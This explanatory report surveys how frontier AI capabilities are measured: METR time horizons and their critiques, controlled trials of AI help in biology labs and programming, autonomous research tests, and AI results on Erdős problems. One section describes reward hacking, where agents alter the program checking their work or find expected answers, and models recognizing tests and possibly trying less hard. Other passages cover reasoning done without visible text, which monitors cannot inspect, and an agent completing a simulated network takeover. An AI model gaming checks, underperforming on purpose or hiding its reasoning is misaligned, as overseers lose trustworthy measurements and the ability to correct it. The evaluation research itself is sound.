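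METR made a further correction in March 2026 to fix a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent estimates by up to about a fifth. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned in its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had been usable for measuring the best models at the 50% level for less than four months.

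### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update covers publicly available models and abilities that matter for AI R&D acceleration, the speed-up of AI development from using AI to do the research. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

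The exponential trend continued. Faisal, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relays a report by The Information that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That rate means tenfold growth in a year. The two reported figures fit the earlier series fairly well. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This comparison is rough because it spans two sets of tasks, and especially because the true February figure could be anywhere between 5 and 66 hours.

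METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

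One would expect this pattern from training on checkable answers. It matters for whether AI can take over AI research, because that research includes designing good evaluations, and whoever designs one has to decide what is worth measuring before there is anything to score. An agent that can finish a week-long programming task may still need a person to choose the task.

But a result of zero shows only that the models fell short of the bar, and a design that narrowly missed it would count the same as a hopeless one. METR's staff are also hard to satisfy because they design evaluations for a living, and a company without such specialists might have found some of the designs useful. To learn whether the models are getting closer, METR would need to repeat the exercise with a scale that also separates bad designs from nearly good ones. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical of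 predictions of very rapid change, welcomed the more creative tasks and said that much more such work was needed.

### Tidy tasks and scarce timings

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so unlike real work that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his evidence is METR's own list of differences. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. The agents never have to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require them to conserve a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

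Kwa and colleagues had tested how much this matters. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is good evidence against the suggestion that progress is confined to the tidiest problems, but a weaker reply to Witkin's main point, because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that horizons in real research work are far shorter than METR's.

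Unlike ordinary employees, the people in the comparison also come to each task with no knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues took some real problems from METR's own software and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results on these problems matched their time horizons only when task length was measured by the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The shorter times are the better starting point for estimating how much of an experienced colleague's day an agent could take over.

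Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, whom he describes as the researchers' peers. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and a typical task had about four attempts. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Among the long tasks of January 2026, the share was 26 out of 31, and these tasks largely determine METR's estimates for the newest models.

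In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler tested how much such uncertainty matters. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

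If all the human times are three times too long, every model's horizon is also three times too long. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time can change only if the proportional error grows or shrinks with task length.

Errors of that sort are possible. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. If experts tend to overestimate how long the longest tasks would take, horizons have grown more slowly than it shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for the first bias with the published data and asked METR for more. Witkin's objections are therefore a good reason to doubt any particular number of hours, but a weaker reason to doubt that the number has grown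 quickly.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

When METR published the result for Claude Mythos Preview, some commentators took it as a sign that nobody could measure the limits of AI any more. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that "50% is a low bar". In his view, unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI, and a chart based on a 50% success rate doesn't address it. He added that the chart covers only software tasks.

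How much the low 50% success threshold matters depends on the use. An agent that fails half the time can't be trusted to run a payroll on its own, but it may be very useful to a programmer who can check its work in five minutes and has an even chance of saving a day.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR examined GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all tasks and models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same model on the same task gave the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent.

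Users who learn which tasks a model can handle will therefore get successful results much more than 50% of the time. Retrying after a failure helps less than it would if attempts were independent, in which case three attempts at 50% would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. Extra attempts are wasted on any tasks the model always fails.

METR replies to Marcus that the 80% horizon shows a similar trend, so requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon without slowing its growth much. There is some room for doubt, because 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons in the 2025 study, while the ratio is about ten for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon is so wide that this difference could easily be noise. If it isn't, the length of tasks that models complete half the time has grown faster than the length they complete 80% of the time.

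Marcus is right that METR's suite can still measure longer horizons at the 80% level. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about an hour, well below the length at which METR has too few tasks and human timings, so the 80% figure is better for tracking the newest models on the older suite. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used the 80% level in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and found a doubling time of 4.2 months.

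METR has found exponential trends in several other fields similar to the one for software tasks, though the time horizons differ widely between fields. The idea of a time horizon hardly applies to some kinds of work. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. A two-hour film takes two hours to watch whether the question about it is easy or hard.

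### Human time and difficulty for an AI

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in METR's equation with a flexible function of log₂ t, whose shape they estimated from the data. In a fuller version of their model, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task, so that two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

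The function was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been held out. Their curves were more accurate than METR's on all 12 measures they used. The gain came largely from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals. The chart's values in hours and minutes are therefore least reliable for models of roughly the GPT-4 generation.

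Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it back into human time, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published series almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Longer tasks could bring a more serious problem, because the roughly straight relationship between task difficulty and human time may not continue beyond the current range. If 20-hour and 200-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, a slightly better model could move from a 20-hour horizon to a 200-hour one, and the chart would show a large jump. If difficulty instead rises steeply over that range, real progress would look like stagnation. The November update extends METR's measurements into this range, so its 3.6-month doubling time depends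 on a relationship that researchers have had little chance to check. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so that readers can see any flat or steep stretches.

### Cheating and recognition of tests

An agent can sometimes get the scorer to record a success without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or altering the program that checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review these runs and change the scores where necessary.

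In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The underlying success rates may have differed much less, because the curve is shallow and a moderate rise in success on the longest tasks greatly increases the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. If the curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6's, a model with an 11-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing an 11-hour task, and a model with a 270-hour horizon would have an 87% chance of completing the same task. The larger estimate was also about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it was an extrapolation from the curve. METR did not consider its figures for this model robust.

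When an agent cheats, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Counting such runs as failures understates the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. Leaving them out skews the remaining runs toward easy tasks, since agents probably cheat more often on tasks they find hard. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, but this takes time and works only for loopholes the testers have noticed. Any cheating they miss counts as success and makes the measured time horizon too long.

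Tests are also less informative when a model recognizes them. Testers use a model's performance in tests to predict its performance in ordinary use, which assumes that it behaves in much the same way in both settings. A model that can tell them apart might try less hard in a test, if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions, or it might behave more carefully than it otherwise would. A low score is then weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, and good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model has changed its behaviour, but the problem seems to be growing. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

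### Cyber attacks and unwritten reasoning

AISI also applies time horizons to cybersecurity, measuring the hacking tasks agents can do by how long those tasks take human experts. By May 2026, the newest models were doing better on these tasks than AISI's earlier trend implied. The method suits cybersecurity well because an attack either works or doesn't, but for the same reason AI will probably improve faster there than in most other fields.

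Tests of isolated tasks don't show whether an agent can carry out a complete attack. To measure this, AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI counts how many steps an agent completes, so even failed attempts provide information. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. If the steps were independent and the agent had only one try at each, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step.

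This comes closer to answering Marcus's complaint about reliability than a 50% horizon does, since failing at any one step can stop the whole attack. But ten attempts is a small sample, and some steps take more work than others, so an agent that reaches step 22 has not necessarily done two thirds of the work. The network also had no active defenders, so finishing the attack shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network once it has a way in, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

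Researchers have also used METR's method to measure how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. This matters for safety because people can check written reasoning for signs of deception or other dangerous intentions, but have much less insight into what happens inside the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave models easy mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), he estimated a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with horizons doubling about every nine months.

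METR's estimate for the same model, with written reasoning and tools, was 320 minutes. The two figures come from different kinds of task, so their ratio doesn't measure how much writing helps. Greenblatt's human times are also rough, because he had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate them instead of timing people. Still, a horizon of a few minutes suggests that late-2025 models needed to write out their reasoning to solve long problems, which gave people something to monitor. If the nine-month doubling time held, that horizon would reach about half an hour after a little over two years.

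## Controlled experiments on research work

Time horizons and test scores measure how a model does on prepared tasks, but not how much it changes people's work. A student might get excellent advice from a model and still ruin the experiment, or might have found the same advice in a textbook. To measure the model's effect, researchers need a comparison group to estimate how people would have done without it.

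Estimates of AI's effect on research work are most reliable when experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without AI. If people choose for themselves, the most skilled may be the first to use AI, and they would have done better anyway. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so AI is the likely cause of any difference too large to be chance.

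Some experiments measure uplift, or how much more people achieve with AI than without it. Others compare experts with an AI agent working alone. These comparisons are more useful for predicting whether AI could take over research.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In written tests, language models can troubleshoot virology protocols better than most experts. But someone who wants to produce a virus also has to keep cells alive and handle tiny volumes of liquid. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help beginners with this laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety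 filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday in the laboratory. They had taken a safety course and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody taught them any biology. For each of five tasks, they received only the goal and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

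The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to about 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

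The AI group did better on partial measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect, and an analysis chosen after seeing the data deserves less weight than a planned one. Most plausibly, the models helped a little.

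In the chat logs, the models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which may explain why they didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a hand technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

### What the trial could have missed

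A study's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. It depends on the number of participants and, when the outcome is success or failure, on how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the study would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine people completed them.

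With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The trial would therefore probably have missed the effect if AI had nearly doubled the number of beginners who succeeded. Five people succeeded with the internet alone, so the AI group would have needed about 13 successes for the difference to be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, the trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

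The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as the rise to 40% that its planners thought possible. It provides little evidence for or against a doubling, which would matter greatly to anyone worried about biological weapons.

The trial also tested models that are now old. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end. Time horizons for software tasks more than quadrupled between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Progress in software doesn't establish progress in biology, but newer models may well avoid some of the errors that held participants back. For instance, developers can train models on DNA sequence tasks because a program can check the sequences. Help with hand technique may improve more slowly. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn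 against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Programmers with and without AI

Software developers produce results much faster than beginners in a laboratory, so a trial can collect hundreds of outcomes from a few people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first such trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

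Because the developers described every task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. Each developer also worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people mattered less.

The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

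Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the models lacked much of the unwritten knowledge the work required. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. A programmer new to a project might have saved time with the same tools.

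METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

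Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the estimates suggest, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

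This kind of bias can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time needed for three of them by 80% but doesn't speed up the rest. The average saving is 24%. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial will show no saving, and recruiting more developers who do the same won't correct the result.

An outside reanalysis is consistent with this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were mostly of that kind, the trial underestimated the benefit. Nobody can tell by how much, because AI may have saved the most time on the tasks that developers refused to submit.

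Timing the work had also become difficult because some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. The hours they recorded no longer matched the effort each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", though it still says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up considerably. The measured differences could be due to chance, so that conclusion depends heavily on METR's view of the bias and its conversations with participants.

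### Agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do a research project on its own, which a trial of uplift can't show. The test used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the answers were neither online nor in the model's training data. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differs from the data it was built for.

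The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics processors and full access to the web. Each had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

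The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computer systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with a bug in the harness and other practical matters. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

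The agents failed at deciding what to do with those ideas. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they didn't work, concluded that the model contained no such signal. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

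As in METR's tests of judgment tasks, the agents did worst where the standard of success was hard to define. But two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded on 78% of such questions would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger than that figure suggests, because both papers got low grades and neither came close to acceptance. Another run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, had most of the same problems.

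The comparison with people was also uneven. The human authors had far more time and computing power, although the agents had to answer only one question from each paper and didn't use all the resources they had. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway progress, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. Researchers could remove most of these doubts by giving human teams the same questions and six days to answer them, and having experts grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

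### What a research budget buys

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that compares agents and people by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress on a problem as a person would with the same money. The agent makes more progress at smaller budgets, and the person does at larger ones. The measure depends on agents making quick gains at first and then running out of ideas sooner than people do. An agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no expenditure horizon.

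METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier note, METR (2026) pointed out that such contests are useful for comparing agents with people because their long history shows roughly how much human effort each gain took.

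To estimate that effort, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken about 142 hours and reduced the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every contribution from the code and discussion, and scaled the result up because the model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If A(x) is the agent's percentage gain after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the value of x at which

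A(x) = x / 2,500

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each over five days, starting from the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, with a final gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's was $3,300, with a final gain of about 1.5%. At the assumed rate, a person with $10,000 would have gained 4%.

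The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. He rejected some of the other changes because they were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

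| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

When the assumed cost rises tenfold, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the run's budget, so it depends on a guess about what further spending would have achieved. The $2,500 figure may well be too low, because one contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion in addition to the work on his 18 records. That is 28 hours per record, more than the six improvements' average of 24 hours. If METR counted this time, human progress would look more expensive and the agents' horizons would be longer.

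The dollar figures are therefore rough, but the agents' gains are small whatever the assumed human cost. METR thinks a more efficient harness would make the runs cheaper without raising the largest gain much. Running experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which suggests that cheaper models alone would not make this kind of research cheap. The contest also gives agents a single number to improve, so even a long horizon wouldn't show that an agent can choose a research question. METR also didn't test people working with agents, which is how most researchers use AI.

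### Trials and the pace of new models

The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and its results came out the following February. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost fourfold in that time. Even quick experiments fall behind new models. METR published its expenditure horizons on 21 July 2026, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that they don't cover the newer Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

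The delay weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. A finding that AI gives little or no help goes out of date with each new model. If a trial had shown that AI greatly helps beginners produce viruses, the finding would still be worrying a year later, because newer models are unlikely to help less.

Researchers can save the most time by measuring human performance once and comparing each new model with it. METR could test another model on the speedrun in about a week, and Kirgis and colleagues could do the same with their questions. This approach doesn't measure uplift, since nobody works with the AI. The tests also become less reliable over time. Once a paper is public, later models may have been trained on it, and METR found that models could recall many of the speedrun's older records. The human record also changes as contributors start to use AI.

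METR is considering several ways to keep people in the experiment. Shorter trials with higher pay should reduce refusals, but they cost more per hour and leave out long projects. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but set tasks can be unlike real work. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled much of the model's training data. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent developers from withholding tasks. However, more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need a larger sample because it could no longer compare each person's work under both conditions.

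In a laboratory, a shorter trial would leave even fewer people with a finished product. Researchers could instead count the intermediate steps each participant reaches. Almost everyone reaches some, so the same participants would provide more information. Hong and colleagues saw the clearest signs of a benefit in these steps. However, the trial's AI group got further through the procedure without finishing more often, so better progress does not necessarily mean that more people finish.

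Usage logs and questionnaires are even faster, but they have no comparison group. People's own estimates are a poor substitute, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

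## Case reports of discoveries and unauthorized actions

Doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, such as someone who has a previously unrecorded reaction to a drug. One well-documented case proves that the reaction can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because the report leaves out everyone who took the drug and was fine. Much of the most striking evidence about AI has the same form, such as a company's announcement that its model has solved an old mathematical problem, or its admission that its agents have broken into another company's computers.

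One verified case is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do something. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the AI solutions to open mathematical problems as an "existence proof" in this sense. But a single announced solution doesn't show how often a model succeeds. The announcement could look the same whether the model solves one problem in ten or one in ten thousand. The number of announcements can also grow just because more people are trying. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce about one solution in 100 attempts and ten in 1,000.

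*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". It describes the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. Tao also objected that companies rarely disclose what the work cost or how much mathematicians steered it.

The count of successes can also be wrong. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Finding existing solutions is useful, but it is a very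 different ability from solving open problems.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Less than a year later, Bloom and Epoch AI built a test that counts the failures. In August 2026 Bloom's site listed 652 open Erdős problems, and he chose the 68 he found most interesting and difficult. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and a limit of 72 hours. It has mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but no internet access or human help. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program then confirms that the model has proved or disproved the exact statement Epoch AI set. People chose the problems and checked the wording of many of them.

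GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom estimated an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution when failed attempts are included, assuming $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI guessed them, and the failed attempts actually cost about $550 each. Epoch AI discarded a third solution because it cost $405.

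Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, including a conjecture from 1931 that it disproved. The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
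| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 of the others | 0 of 172 |

As in METR's timed tasks, success depended much more on the problem than on luck. The model could reliably solve two of these problems and probably could not solve most of the rest with a similar budget.

The score may understate the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. But the test measures only the ability to answer questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics.

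The running record in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Bloom had fixed the list beforehand, so nobody could pick the easy problems afterwards, which makes 17 of 68 better evidence than 17 solutions drawn from anywhere in mathematics. The count still isn't a score, because the solvers outside Epoch AI had no common budget and no public count of attempts.

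### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August, when it announced ten results. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged then that attempts on other major problems had failed, but OpenAI did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

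Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%. This is not directly comparable to the 3% on Bloom's list, because some of the 372 groups contain only partial progress and nobody outside the company can judge how hard the 4,000 problems were. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions are so specific or contradict what experts believed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If it did, it could have chosen questions it was able to answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

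OpenAI put the average cost of a result at the computing power of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If each failed problem used as much, the cost per result was

(4,000 / 372) × 3 ≈ 32 hours.

The real figure may be higher, because a model can stop once it has a proof but may use its whole budget on a problem it can't solve. Even so, 32 hours of computing is little for a result that might take a mathematician months, if the result is correct and worth having.

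The human contribution is harder to determine. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one agent answering one prompt. The company did not publish the prompts, and in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until others can run the model. A few results departed from the usual procedure, including one about the Riemann zeta function. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people edited the write-up of that result.

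About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each group has one main result and only those with Lean proofs count, the rate falls from 9% to about 4%. People have to check the rest by reading them. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

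The withdrawal of three manuscripts out of 722 (0.4%) doesn't establish the error rate, because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts by then. Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Reading them will be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

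### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means, and that the accompanying paper explains the same proof.

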